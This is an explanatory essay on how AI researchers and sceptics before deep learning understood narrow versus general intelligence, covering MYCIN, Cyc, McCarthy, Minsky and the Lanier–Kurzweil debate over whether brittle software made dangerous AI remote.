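# What people believed about general intelligence in AI before deep learning, and how it shaped the first arguments about AI risk

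## What did "narrow", "general" and "brittle" mean in AI before deep learning?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that need intelligence when people do them. Since about 2012 the field has relied mostly on deep learning, in which engineers run examples through a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units in many layers, to adjust the links between the units. Before that, researchers mostly wrote a program's knowledge in by hand. Such a program could match specialists at one job and be useless at another, as nearly everyone who thought about AI in the 2000s agreed.

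People drew very different conclusions from the failures of AI programs before deep learning. Those who built hand-written programs thought the programs lacked knowledge and began adding more. Sceptics took the failures as a sign that thinking machines were far off or impossible. A small group of writers worried about what would happen if somebody built a machine with general intelligence, and many of the arguments about AI risk that people still use come from their essays. A medical program from the 1970s helps explain the terms needed to follow these groups.

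### Symbolic AI and the expert system

Symbolic AI is AI built from explicit symbols and rules that people write. In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed it "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. For a long time people had mostly just called it AI. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a Stanford team's book about its medical program, defines AI as a whole by its "symbolic, nonalgorithmic methods of problem solving". The methods are symbolic because most of what a doctor knows is not numerical, and nonalgorithmic because the program uses rules of thumb, which often work but carry no guarantee. For example, a safecracker who tries every combination is following an algorithm, while one who listens for the tumblers to drop is using a rule of thumb.

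An expert system is a program that applies hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. It has two main parts, a store of rules (the knowledge base) and a procedure for applying them (the inference engine). MYCIN, the Stanford program, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. One of its rules, which van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives in full, comes to this:

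> IF the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), AND it is rod-shaped, AND it grows without oxygen, THEN conclude with strength 0.6 that it is a bacteroides.

MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism that a laboratory has grown from a patient's blood, for example, the program fetches every rule whose conclusion bears on an organism's identity, including this one, and checks the conditions. If the patient's record has no result for the staining test, the program looks for other rules that could supply one. If no rule supplies one, it prints a question for the physician. If the physician doesn't know, the program drops the rule. When all of this rule's three conditions match, the rule "fires", and the program adds "bacteroides, 0.6" to the patient's record.

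The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It is not quite a probability, though the idea borrows from probability theory. When the conditions are uncertain, the program uses the lowest certainty factor among them. If the stain and the shape are certain and the third condition has a factor of 0.8, the whole premise gets 0.8, and the certainty of the conclusion falls below 0.6.

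A conclusion can then trigger another rule. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe lists one that uses the first rule's conclusion: if the organism is a bacteroides, choose from five drugs, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at the top (0.99 each) and tetracycline well down the list (0.28). Together, the two rules lead from a laboratory slide to a prescription, and the rest of MYCIN's medical reasoning consists of chains like this one.

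### Brittleness

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reported that MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about level with specialists in bacterial disease. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense, and he used MYCIN to show what they do without it. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course was finished.

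Cholera kills through fluid loss, which continues while the antibiotic works. In the *Common Sense Knowledge* section of the lecture, McCarthy explained why MYCIN misses this. Its rules lead from facts about the patient to a treatment, but the program does not predict what happens to the patient next, so it cannot answer a question like "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" The doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects of treatment, but the program contains only their conclusions.

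MYCIN can hold information only about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, not about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. McCarthy (1986), in *Expert Systems and Common Sense*, added that if a user enters that the patient is dead, the program prints "unrecognized response". It prints the same for bacteria that were understood only after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease.

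McCarthy called these programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and "usually don't recognize their own limitations".

The first part is right about MYCIN, but van Melle was also right that a programmer can add or delete a rule without upsetting the others, which he counted among the advantages of rules. Somebody could have fixed the cholera case by adding a rule about replacing fluids. But a new rule covers only a case that somebody has thought of, and a program that forecasts the course of an illness needs kinds of facts that MYCIN could not represent.

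The cholera prescription is the more worrying failure because it looks just like MYCIN's good prescriptions. An "Unrecognized response" message is fairly safe, because the physician can see that something has gone wrong.

Still, this is a single example with no error rate, and McCarthy did not suggest that MYCIN would kill anyone. A physician would presumably notice the diarrhoea and treat it. In the discussion after the lecture, McCarthy said it was not clear that MYCIN needed common sense, since the physician was supposed to supply it. Chess programs worked without any. Problems would arise with programs that had to work without a sensible person present.

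### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

One could always write more rules, and people did, slowly. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, which is roughly a hundred a year for one corner of medicine. For each rule a physician normally put a piece of practice into English and a programmer turned it into code. Van Melle noted that medical decisions did not always fit the simple format, and that the backward order of reasoning tripped up experts who were new to it. (Some of them did feel that the exercise had made their own views more consistent.)

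AI researchers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A textbook chapter, *Learning Linear Causal Models*, traces the idea to a 1977 paper by Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped to start DENDRAL, the chemistry program from which MYCIN grew. The chapter adds that the problem is worse for the many tasks that have no human expert to interview. Common sense is also hard to collect, because facts such as that dead patients need no antibiotics are so obvious that nobody thinks to mention them. The most determined attempt to write such facts down was Cyc, a project that began in the mid-1980s.

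The other possible solution was to let programs learn for themselves. McCarthy told the same audience that this had not worked because programs, which had been learning from experience since the 1950s, could only learn better values for numbers that a programmer had already put there. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned in this way, and no setting of its numbers would produce some of the behaviour one would want from it. McCarthy called changing a program in any deeper way "education by brain surgery".

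### Narrow AI and AGI

In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) judged that expert systems had partly fulfilled the dream of a super-intelligent computer, "for narrow areas of human endeavor". An AI system is narrow in this sense if it is competent in only one domain, however well it performs there, so even a chess program that beats every human player is narrow.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to learn and act across most of the domains that people can. The contrast between AGI and narrow AI became standard through a book of essays, *Artificial General Intelligence*. In it, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that the "vast bulk" of the field was doing narrow AI, such as programs for chess, diagnosis, driving and algebra. They thought general intelligence had been the field's original aim and that most researchers had dropped it because it was hard. They called for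 a system that could solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones it did not know about when it was built. The serious estimates they had heard of when this would happen, from people who thought it possible, ranged from five or ten years to centuries.

Their preface claims to "christen" the subject, which turned out to be not quite right. Goertzel later recounted in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 the two editors needed a better title than "Real AI", and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The writer Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI", but in philosophy "strong AI" meant the view that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

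Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Gubrud's paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, is about arms races. It defines the term by what the systems can do, which is to reason with general knowledge and stand in for a person in almost any industrial or military job. So the earliest use Goertzel knew of was already in a paper about danger, though the danger was war between states.

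Nobody has settled how general an AI system must be to count as "general". Goertzel conceded that no real system will ever be totally general. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, some eminent computer scientists hold that large language models, networks trained on huge amounts of text, have already achieved general intelligence.

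### Neural networks around 2005

Neural networks existed throughout this period but were out of fashion in the early 2000s, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls their second winter. Researchers found that networks with many layers were finicky and took a lot of computation to train. The support vector machine, a rival method that sorts examples into classes by finding the widest possible gap between them, had a solid mathematical basis and worked better for most purposes.

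Neural networks had some successes before deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) records that in 2003 one network read a standard set of handwritten digits with a record error of 0.4%, and that others were beginning to match the established method of speech recognition. These were also narrow systems, each trained for one task. No network of 2005 could hold a conversation or write a working program on request, and recognising the objects in ordinary photographs was still very hard. Hardly anyone was trying to build general intelligence with neural networks. Goertzel and Pennachin found that most ambitious AGI projects had been symbolic, and they could name only a handful that used neural networks. Someone writing about the future of AI in 2005 therefore had little reason to expect much from them.

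### A short timeline

- 1980s: Companies take up expert systems. In 1985 the main international AI conference draws more than 7,500 people to Los Angeles. A year later Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, are already warning of "unrealistic expectations".
- Mid-1990s: Funding and publications fall across AI, in what *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) counts as the field's second winter. Work on learning from data carries on with less attention.
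- Around 2000: Support vector machines dominate practical pattern recognition.
- 2007: Goertzel and Pennachin's book appears.
- 2012: AlexNet, a deep neural network, wins an image recognition contest. Its rivals relied on features that people had designed by hand, and *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017) describes the margin as "stunning".
- 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model that can attempt a new task from a description and a few examples in plain text.
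- 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5 in August. Fortune (2026) reported that it scored 57% on a test of general intelligence that covers ten cognitive domains, the best result of any model its designers tried.
- Late 2026: Newer models have replaced GPT-5. The leading systems are trained generalists, meaning single networks that get broad abilities from training on data and not from hand-written rules.

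### Three beliefs

The arguments of the 2000s rested on three beliefs about general intelligence. They are easy to confuse, and some people held all three, but none depends on the others.

1. Hand-coded programs stay narrow. A program made of hand-written rules works in the domain its authors had in mind and breaks outside it, as MYCIN did with cholera. Nearly everyone accepted this about the programs that existed. Whether it would still be true of a hand-written program with vastly more knowledge was another matter, and McCarthy, who wanted to set out common sense in formal logic, plainly hoped not.

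2. A general mind would be deliberately designed, with its goal written in. Its makers would understand the parts because they had built them, and somewhere in the code there would be a statement of what the machine was for. One could accept the first belief and doubt this one. Hugo de Garis, a contributor to Goertzel and Pennachin's book, wanted to evolve neural circuits by a kind of artificial selection and then piece them together into a mind, which leaves a good deal that nobody designed.

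3. The parts of general intelligence, language included, would arrive late and together. Researchers had a half-joking name, "AI-complete", for problems that they thought only a general intelligence could solve, and the usual examples were vision and the understanding of ordinary language. Goertzel and Pennachin supplied a reason that points the same way: the best method for building one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best method for building it as part of a whole. On this belief, nobody should expect a machine that talks fluently about almost anything until the rest of a general mind is more or less ready too.

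## What did the builders of symbolic AI think would make a program general?

The people who wrote AI programs by hand knew the programs were narrow, and several had a theory of what was missing. McCarthy thought it was a language for stating everyday facts. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought a mind needs many methods and researchers kept looking for one best method. Douglas Lenat, another computer scientist, thought programs lacked the everyday facts themselves, and he spent almost forty years getting people to type them in, which was the only full-scale trial of any of these ideas.

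### A language for common sense

In 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues proposed the General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a general program. It treats a problem as turning one expression into another by permitted steps, much as a pupil turns 2x + 6 = 10 into x = 2. For a new subject, one supplies new expressions and steps, while the machinery of goals and subgoals stays the same. McCarthy, in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), credited it as the first system to separate that machinery from the subject. He thought it failed as a general problem solver because most problems don't take the form of turning one expression into another, and most of what people know when they solve problems is hard to write down as rules for doing so.

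McCarthy lectured on generality in 1971, when he received the Turing Award, but never managed to write the lecture up. Fifteen years later he found the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". Nobody knew how to make a database of common sense that any program could consult, and he called finding a language for such a database "the key problem of generality in AI".

He proposed formal logic, because a fact stated in logic can serve many purposes. For example, a program that knows colliding objects make a noise could use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one. If it heard brakes squeal but no crash, it could also conclude that two cars had missed each other. A rule in an expert system like MYCIN usually serves only the purpose its author had in mind.

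Logic can also make statements about all the members of a group without listing them. McCarthy's example is canning. A container is sterile if somebody has sealed it and every bacterium inside is dead:

> sealed(c) AND for every b: (if b is a bacterium in c, then b is dead) → sterile(c)

A container is sterile if every bacterium in it is dead. An expert system can apply this definition only to particular bacteria, one at a time. A program that can reason with "for every" can work out that heating a sealed can will sterilise it, since heat kills any bacterium, so it could in principle discover canning.

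Exceptions were harder to handle. Birds fly, but penguins don't, nor do dead birds or birds with their feet in concrete, and the list of exceptions is endless. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, so McCarthy and others worked out "nonmonotonic" reasoning, which allows this. The rule becomes "a bird flies unless something about it is abnormal", and the program assumes a bird is normal unless the facts it has imply otherwise. A programmer can then add a separate statement about penguins without changing the rule.

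A critic could still find a setting in which almost any statement fails. For example, it is unclear whether a book is "on" the table if something lies between them, or if both are in a spacecraft with hardly any gravity. McCarthy concluded that no context is the most general one, and suggested attaching a context to every statement. He admitted that the common sense database still seemed "elusive". He also said he might give up on logic if people using other methods were "having significant success in achieving generality", though nobody was in 1987.

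### Lenat's case against learning from scratch

Lenat started out in machine learning. His program AM (Automated Mathematician), from 1976, began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. One rule was to try a looser version of any concept with very few examples. AM got as far as the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat, who was watching the output, supplied the familiar names. After that, AM stopped finding interesting concepts.

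Lenat explained this with a rough calculation. Each discovery drew on about two dozen rules of thumb, and each rule contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so a program with N rules should make about N discoveries and then stall. Unlike AM, its successor EURISKO could write new rules. In the early 1980s Lenat used it to design fleets that won a war-game tournament two years running, but it too eventually stopped making discoveries.

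One cause was how the programs stored knowledge. AM's concepts were short pieces of code. A small change to the code for a mathematical function often gives another function worth looking at, but a small change to the code for a rule of thumb mostly gives nonsense. McCarthy made a similar point about an older experiment, in which a program learned by randomly changing its own instructions. It learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another.

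Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, wrote that machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had all failed to scale up "for want of a substantial base of real world knowledge". In their view, people learn a new thing by comparing it with something they already know and noting the differences. A child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car is making such a comparison, but taking it too far. The more people know, the more they can learn, and no AI system had yet started with a large stock of knowledge.

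Lenat concluded that people would have to enter the first large stock of common sense by hand, because a program needs common sense before it can read and cannot pick it up by reading. Lenat's team illustrated the first problem in *Common Sense Reasoning*, a 2006 report, with two sentences: "The police arrested the protestors because they feared violence" and "The police arrested the protestors because they advocated violence". A reader needs to know something about police and protestors to tell who "they" are in each. The second problem is that writers leave out what everybody knows. Lenat (1995) gave the example that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

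There are really two claims here: that a learner needs a lot of background knowledge, and that only people can put it there. AM and EURISKO are some evidence for the first. They say very little about the second, since AM learned from its own constructions and never had a large body of data to learn from. (Two early writers on AI risk, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later quarrelled over whether Lenat's theory was any good.)

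### The plan for Cyc

Lenat began Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia", in Austin, Texas, in 1984. A year later, he and his colleagues published a ten-year plan. First, a small group would encode 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, choosing articles as unlike one another as possible. The group would encode the article on lions but leave tigers for later, when someone could copy the lion entry and change the details. Then, from 1988 to 1993, between ten and fifty people would add the remaining 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing existing entries. At a paragraph per person per day, the work would take about 150 person-years.

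Entering knowledge was the first of three such efforts, to be followed by understanding ordinary language and then automated discovery. Anyone who accepted this schedule would have expected a machine to be knowledgeable before it was fluent.

The first article the team tackled was the one on coke, the fuel. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the entry looked like this:

| Slot | Value |
|---|---|
| Kind of | Solid fuel substance |
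| Colour | Grey |
| Ingredients | Carbon, in high abundance |
| Hardness | High |
| Porosity | High |
| Used as input to | Smelting |
| Created as residue in | Coking |

Even this needed correcting, because coke is hard compared with coal but not with diamond. The team replaced "hardness" with hardness relative to other solid fuels. Next they wrote down what readers of the encyclopedia were expected to know already: each half of a split piece of coke is coke, fuel gets used up, and nobody would make coke from coal, and metal from coke and ore, unless the metal was worth more than what went into it. The team was surprised that so much of common sense concerned economics and human motives.

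McCarthy supplied a harder test: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader assumes that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. For a program to infer this, the team had to record that people react only to events they know about, that a person lives for one unbroken stretch of time, and that news about famous people spreads, especially to their rivals. To explain why it spreads, they turned to curiosity and self-importance, which led them to chart human goals.

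All this was meant to fix brittleness. Suppose a medical program has the rule that if a doctor asks "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has x. The rule fails when x is something people lie about. In an ordinary expert system, somebody adds an "unless" clause after noticing each mistake. With Cyc, the programmer states once that asking in an interview is a kind of querying. Cyc's entries link querying to communicating and remembering, and those entries list the conditions for success: the listener must understand, the speaker must want to get the message across, and the memory must be accurate. The program gathers these conditions, applies them to the doctor and the patient, and reverses each one to get six ways the rule could fail. For example, the patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer, or not wanted to tell the truth.

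In principle, this is a good way to handle cases nobody foresaw. But Lenat and colleagues worked it through on only a handful of entries, and a doctor can't determine from a list of possible problems which of them occurred.

### What the typing produced

The slots soon proved too weak to express "All mammals have legs", or what one person believes about another. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a language based on formal logic. It had much of what McCarthy had asked for, including statements that hold by default. Each statement also belongs to a labelled context, so "Vampires exist" can be true in fiction without being true in the real world.

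Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how a program reasons with such statements. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program assumes the opposite, that the person is not smiling, and looks for a contradiction:

1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and people who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that someone they love has accomplished something.
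3. Knowing this makes people happy, and happy people smile, so the person is smiling.

Step 3 contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes, and the steps also explain why. Each rule is only usually true, so this is a strong argument rather than a proof, and a long chain of such steps can go wrong.

Lenat's team had expected Cyc to need at least a million statements. Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues reported in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge* (2005) that by mid-2004 Cyc had 2.2 million statements about more than 250,000 terms, and that it had become apparent it would need substantially more. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues had guessed that the need for new common sense would level off, from dozens of new entries per encyclopedia article to about one for every ten articles. The 2005 report suggests that the need had not levelled off in any useful way.

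Witbrock and colleagues also measured how fast people could enter knowledge. Lightly trained people entered simple facts about terrorist attacks at 96 an hour. Experts managed only about three general rules an hour, and reasoning about new cases depends mostly on such rules. The team then tried generating rules automatically from facts already in Cyc and having a person review them. A reviewer got through about twenty an hour, of which 7.5% were correct and 35% needed only minor editing. That makes one or two correct rules an hour and seven repairable ones, which is better than writing them by hand but still slow if common sense needs millions.

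Cyc kept growing nonetheless. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) puts it at around 25 million rules and assertions covering 1.5 million concepts.

### Minsky, Brooks and Nilsson

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Minsky thought the argument over logic versus neural networks was a waste of time. Symbolic programs could plan and search but were poor with exceptions, analogies and rough resemblances. Networks were good at recognising patterns but poor at reasoning towards a goal or working out the structure of a sentence. He blamed the networks' weaknesses on their uniform design, which left them without a proper short-term memory.

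Minsky wanted both, along with several other ways of representing knowledge and machinery to manage them. When people hear "Mary gave Jack the book", he suggested, they form a picture of the scene, a sense of how the movement feels, an outline of what usually happens when someone gives something, and some guesses about why Mary did it. If one of these doesn't help with the next question, another may. A program with only one representation has no alternative when that one fails. He thought researchers resisted this approach because they admired physics and hoped to explain intelligence with a few principles. He considered biology the better model, since evolution had made the brain out of thousands of specialised parts. His proposal was more a direction for research than a design, and nobody knew how to build the machinery that would manage the different representations.

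Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, disagreed with all of them. From the mid-1980s he made insect-like robots that stored almost no description of the world. Each had layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors. One layer might avoid obstacles, for example, while another on top of it made the robot wander. Brooks argued that a robot that can look at the world hardly needs a model of it. He also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and perceive than it then took to produce reasoning, which suggests that reasoning is the easier part. His criticism applies to Cyc, where "coke" is connected only to other symbols and not to the physical material. But his robots stayed at roughly the level of insects, and he had no detailed plan for getting from there to conversation or medicine.

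Nils Nilsson, a veteran of symbolic AI at Stanford, proposed in 2005 to judge human-level AI by whether machines could do the jobs that people do for pay. He wanted one system with a substantial set of built-in abilities that people could then teach, as an employer trains a new recruit, rather than a separate program for each job. At least one prominent symbolic researcher was by then treating education as central to the problem, although he still expected designers to build the system that would be taught.

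### How Cyc ended

Lenat came to accept part of Minsky's view. His team had first assumed that Cyc would need only one representation of knowledge, an assumption he and Marcus call a "trap". A logic rich enough to express everything people say is far too slow to reason with. The team therefore stored the same knowledge in several forms and wrote specialised reasoners for particular kinds of problem, such as balancing chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general theorem prover, which was supposed to handle whatever the others couldn't, had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

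In 2016 the company Lucid was selling Cyc's abilities to businesses, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). One of its projects helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, which was useful but far from a machine that reads and makes discoveries.

Lenat and Marcus published their paper in July 2023, a month before Lenat died. By then Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years, about thirteen times the 1985 estimate for entering the encyclopedia. They conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not deep or broad enough, that it could not converse as well as ChatGPT, and that it was often too slow. They hoped to combine Cyc with a language model, so that Cyc could check the model's statements and the model could translate English into CycL. In an early trial, OpenAI's GPT-3 translated a sentence asking whether "you" had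 touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation amazed the Cyc team at first glance, but GPT-3 had mistakenly represented the date, instead of "you", as touching the object.

In his obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author and a critic of language models, wrote that many of the people who know about Cyc consider it a failure, though he did not. In April 2025, Yuxi Liu published an obituary for the project itself, which found no evidence of general intelligence after 30 million rules and 200 million dollars. Liu also blamed the secrecy of Cycorp, Lenat's company. Outsiders had access to only a small part of Cyc, so it is hard to say how well it worked. But Lenat had predicted that a large enough knowledge base would let the program start learning for itself, and after four decades there was no public sign of that.

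### Knowledge from text

Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, reported on a workshop of more than 50 researchers who still want something like Cyc. They granted that other methods had made great strides on many of the tasks Lenat intended it for, including translation, speech understanding and grammar correction. Language models hold enormous amounts of knowledge, but implicitly, in the numbers inside the network. The researchers want knowledge that a person can inspect and verify, for jobs like calculating income tax.

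Lenat was right that a general program needs a great deal of knowledge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, "wholeheartedly" agreed, and few people would now dispute it. Lenat's mistake was to think that people had to enter the knowledge first. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and learning what writers take for granted improves its predictions. For example, it can learn that the dead stay dead from millions of books in which characters who die don't reappear, even though hardly any book states the fact. The learning was patchy at first. Lenat and Marcus reported in 2023 that ChatGPT gave a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Still, it could hold a conversation about almost anything, without anyone having typed in a base of common sense.

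McCarthy was right to want facts that a program could use for many purposes. A language model can use facts about bacteria to explain canning, plan a meal or write a story, though it does so without his logical language or the guarantees that made logic attractive to him. Minsky was right that precise rules would never cover the exceptions in everyday life, and language models do sometimes hand exact calculation to other software, as ChatGPT did with Wolfram Alpha in 2023. But he expected networks of uniform design to stay poor at grammar and goal-directed reasoning, and large networks of fairly uniform design learned both.

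## Why did sceptics think that brittle software ruled out dangerous AI?

McCarthy and Lenat treated brittleness as a fault to repair. Others found it reassuring, since a program that fails whenever something unexpected happens is not going to take over the world.

Jaron Lanier, in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), made this case at length. Lanier was a computer scientist who had made his name in virtual reality, and he was arguing with friends and colleagues who expected computers to outstrip people, perhaps by 2020. Some of them looked forward to this, while Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems had just written a magazine cover story about how much it frightened him. Lanier thought they had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones. Put into steps, his argument is roughly this:

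1. Software breaks when it meets something its programmers did not foresee.
2. Faster hardware does not cure this.
3. A machine that could threaten humanity would have to cope with the unforeseen.
4. So the threat is remote.

Lanier argued in detail for the claims about software and hardware, but mostly assumed that a dangerous machine would have to be robust.

### Lanier's case

Lanier wrote that software "breaks before it bends". Six years later, in *The Gory Antigora*, he explained this by comparing programs with DNA. Everyone's genes are different, yet few people have serious birth defects, because a small change in DNA usually has little or no effect. But a small change to a program often crashes it. Evolution can improve an animal through many small changes, keeping those that help, but a programmer learns almost nothing from a crash about what to try next.

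Around 1990, Lanier had a laptop that took about an hour to index its files for searching. His laptop in 2000 had far faster hardware, but the same job ran overnight. Disk capacity had grown more quickly than the speed of the connections used to read the disks, and in many computing jobs the work grows faster than the data. For example, comparing every file with every other file takes 45 comparisons for ten files and 190 for twenty. Large programs also fill up with old code that is hard to change.

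The scenarios that worried Joy require people to first write a program clever enough to design its own successor, and Lanier saw no evidence that they could. He joked that a Windows crash would stop a race of superintelligent robots just as they were about to consume humanity, leaving the robots begging people to reboot them. But he meant the point seriously, and called the maddening qualities of computers "the best insurance our species has" for long-term survival. According to Cave's *Artificial Stupidity* (2001), Lanier had spent a lot of time in his twenties trying to make software that wasn't brittle, and had failed.

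Lanier did consider software that isn't written by hand. Researchers had spent over a decade trying to evolve programs by a kind of artificial selection, and he acknowledged some impressive isolated results but said that software in general had not improved. He also imagined a neural network running on the Linux operating system that grows large and fast enough to have a moment of insight and rewrite the operating system. He doubted this would happen, because in every example he knew, the parts of a system that change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for instance, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

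He still worried about technology. He expected bad software to keep the benefits of biotechnology expensive, so that the very rich might buy something close to immortality while everyone else went without. In the 2006 essay he discussed a similar scenario, in which the owners of digital networks become almost a separate species. He thought brittle software would slow any such "hyper-speed takeoff", but conceded that the scenario would become possible or even normal if somebody found a way to get rid of brittleness.

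### Kurzweil and Raymond reply

Ray Kurzweil, the best-known of the optimists Lanier was attacking, had worked on pattern recognition, including speech recognition. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism". He recalled that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and some of them thought the whole job would take centuries.

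He first disputed the claim that complex software must be brittle, pointing to programs that land airliners and monitor patients in intensive care with very few breakdowns. This is a weak answer. Those programs are reliable because their designers foresaw nearly everything that happens during a landing or at a bedside, which the designers of a robot army could not do.

Kurzweil's other reply was much better. In pattern recognition, programmers mostly used methods that adjust to data, such as neural networks. These could become more complex, he wrote, "without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logical systems". The brain seemed to work this way too. Kurzweil put the useful information in the human genome at about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word, while the brain has some 100 trillion connections. The genome is far too small to list them, so it must specify a process that starts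 with a good deal of randomness and then organises itself as the person interacts with the world. If a brain can develop this way, nobody has to program a mind line by line. Kurzweil said he did not expect people to program intelligence "link by link as in some huge CYC-like expert system".

Kurzweil expected researchers to copy the brain. They would scan it, work out how each of its several hundred regions processed information, and reproduce those methods in software. One researcher, Lloyd Watts, had already modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and his model could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil predicted that the hardware would be cheap enough by 2020 and that the software would be ready by around 2030.

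Eric Raymond, a prominent open-source programmer, answered Lanier's later essay in *Reply to Lanier* (Cato Unbound, 2006), though he did not discuss AI. He thought Lanier was wrong about biology. Changing a single letter in certain genes has drastic effects on a fruit fly, and people seldom see the worst human genetic defects because most of the victims die in the womb. He also thought that Lanier had mistaken the faults of Microsoft Windows for the nature of software. Linux and Macintosh users had far less trouble, he argued, so making software robust was a difficult engineering problem but not a mystery.

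Part of the trouble is that people used "brittle" in two senses. Lanier and Raymond mostly meant programs that crash or are hard to modify, while McCarthy had meant programs that fail outside the cases their designers had in mind. Better engineering helps a lot with crashes, but MYCIN would have recommended tetracycline for cholera even if it had never crashed.

### Dreyfus and Allen on whether it could be done

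Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had a deeper explanation of why programs fail on the unforeseen. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and its later editions, he argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules, even unconsciously. Every practical rule has exceptions, so anyone applying it must judge whether the present situation is a normal one. If they use a second rule to judge that, they must also judge when the second rule applies, and so on without end. People escape the regress because at some point they simply see what a situation calls for. Dreyfus thought they could do this because they have bodies, needs and a human upbringing.

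In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart compared learner drivers, who change gear at a speed the instructor has specified, with experienced drivers, who do it by the feel and sound of the car and often can't say how. The brothers also asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to add up numbers he heard at about one per second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own, which they took as evidence that strong chess does not depend on conscious calculation. It is reasonable evidence, but it comes from only one player and can't exclude the possibility that he was following rules unconsciously.

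If Dreyfus was right, no amount of hand-entered knowledge would have given Lenat's system common sense. McCarthy hoped to handle exceptions by assuming that a bird is normal unless the facts imply otherwise, but on Dreyfus's view, knowing which facts matter is the skill that nobody can write down. That doesn't mean no machine could have the skill. By the late 1980s Dreyfus thought neural networks might avoid his objection, because they can work without a stated theory of the task. He still doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of human life.

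Paul Allen, who had co-founded Microsoft and started an institute for brain science in 2003, also disputed Kurzweil's timetable in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in October 2011 with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. (The "singularity" is the supposed point at which self-improving machines leave human understanding behind.) They agreed with Lanier that faster hardware would not be enough. They thought the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of how the brain produces thought, and they expected a "complexity brake" to slow that research: the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to get any further. They also called existing AI brittle, since a program that plays excellent chess can't use its skill in another game. They thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity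 was near.

Kurzweil replied by pointing again to how little information the genome holds. A brain that grows from so little information must repeat the same designs many times, so he thought understanding it should take less work than Allen expected.

Of the sceptics here, only Lanier used brittleness to argue against the danger itself. Dreyfus and Allen were writing about whether human-level AI was feasible, and when, and neither argued in these works that such a machine would be safe.

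### What AI researchers said when somebody asked

The closest thing to an official view came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman. They talked for several months by email and phone, and met in California in February 2009.

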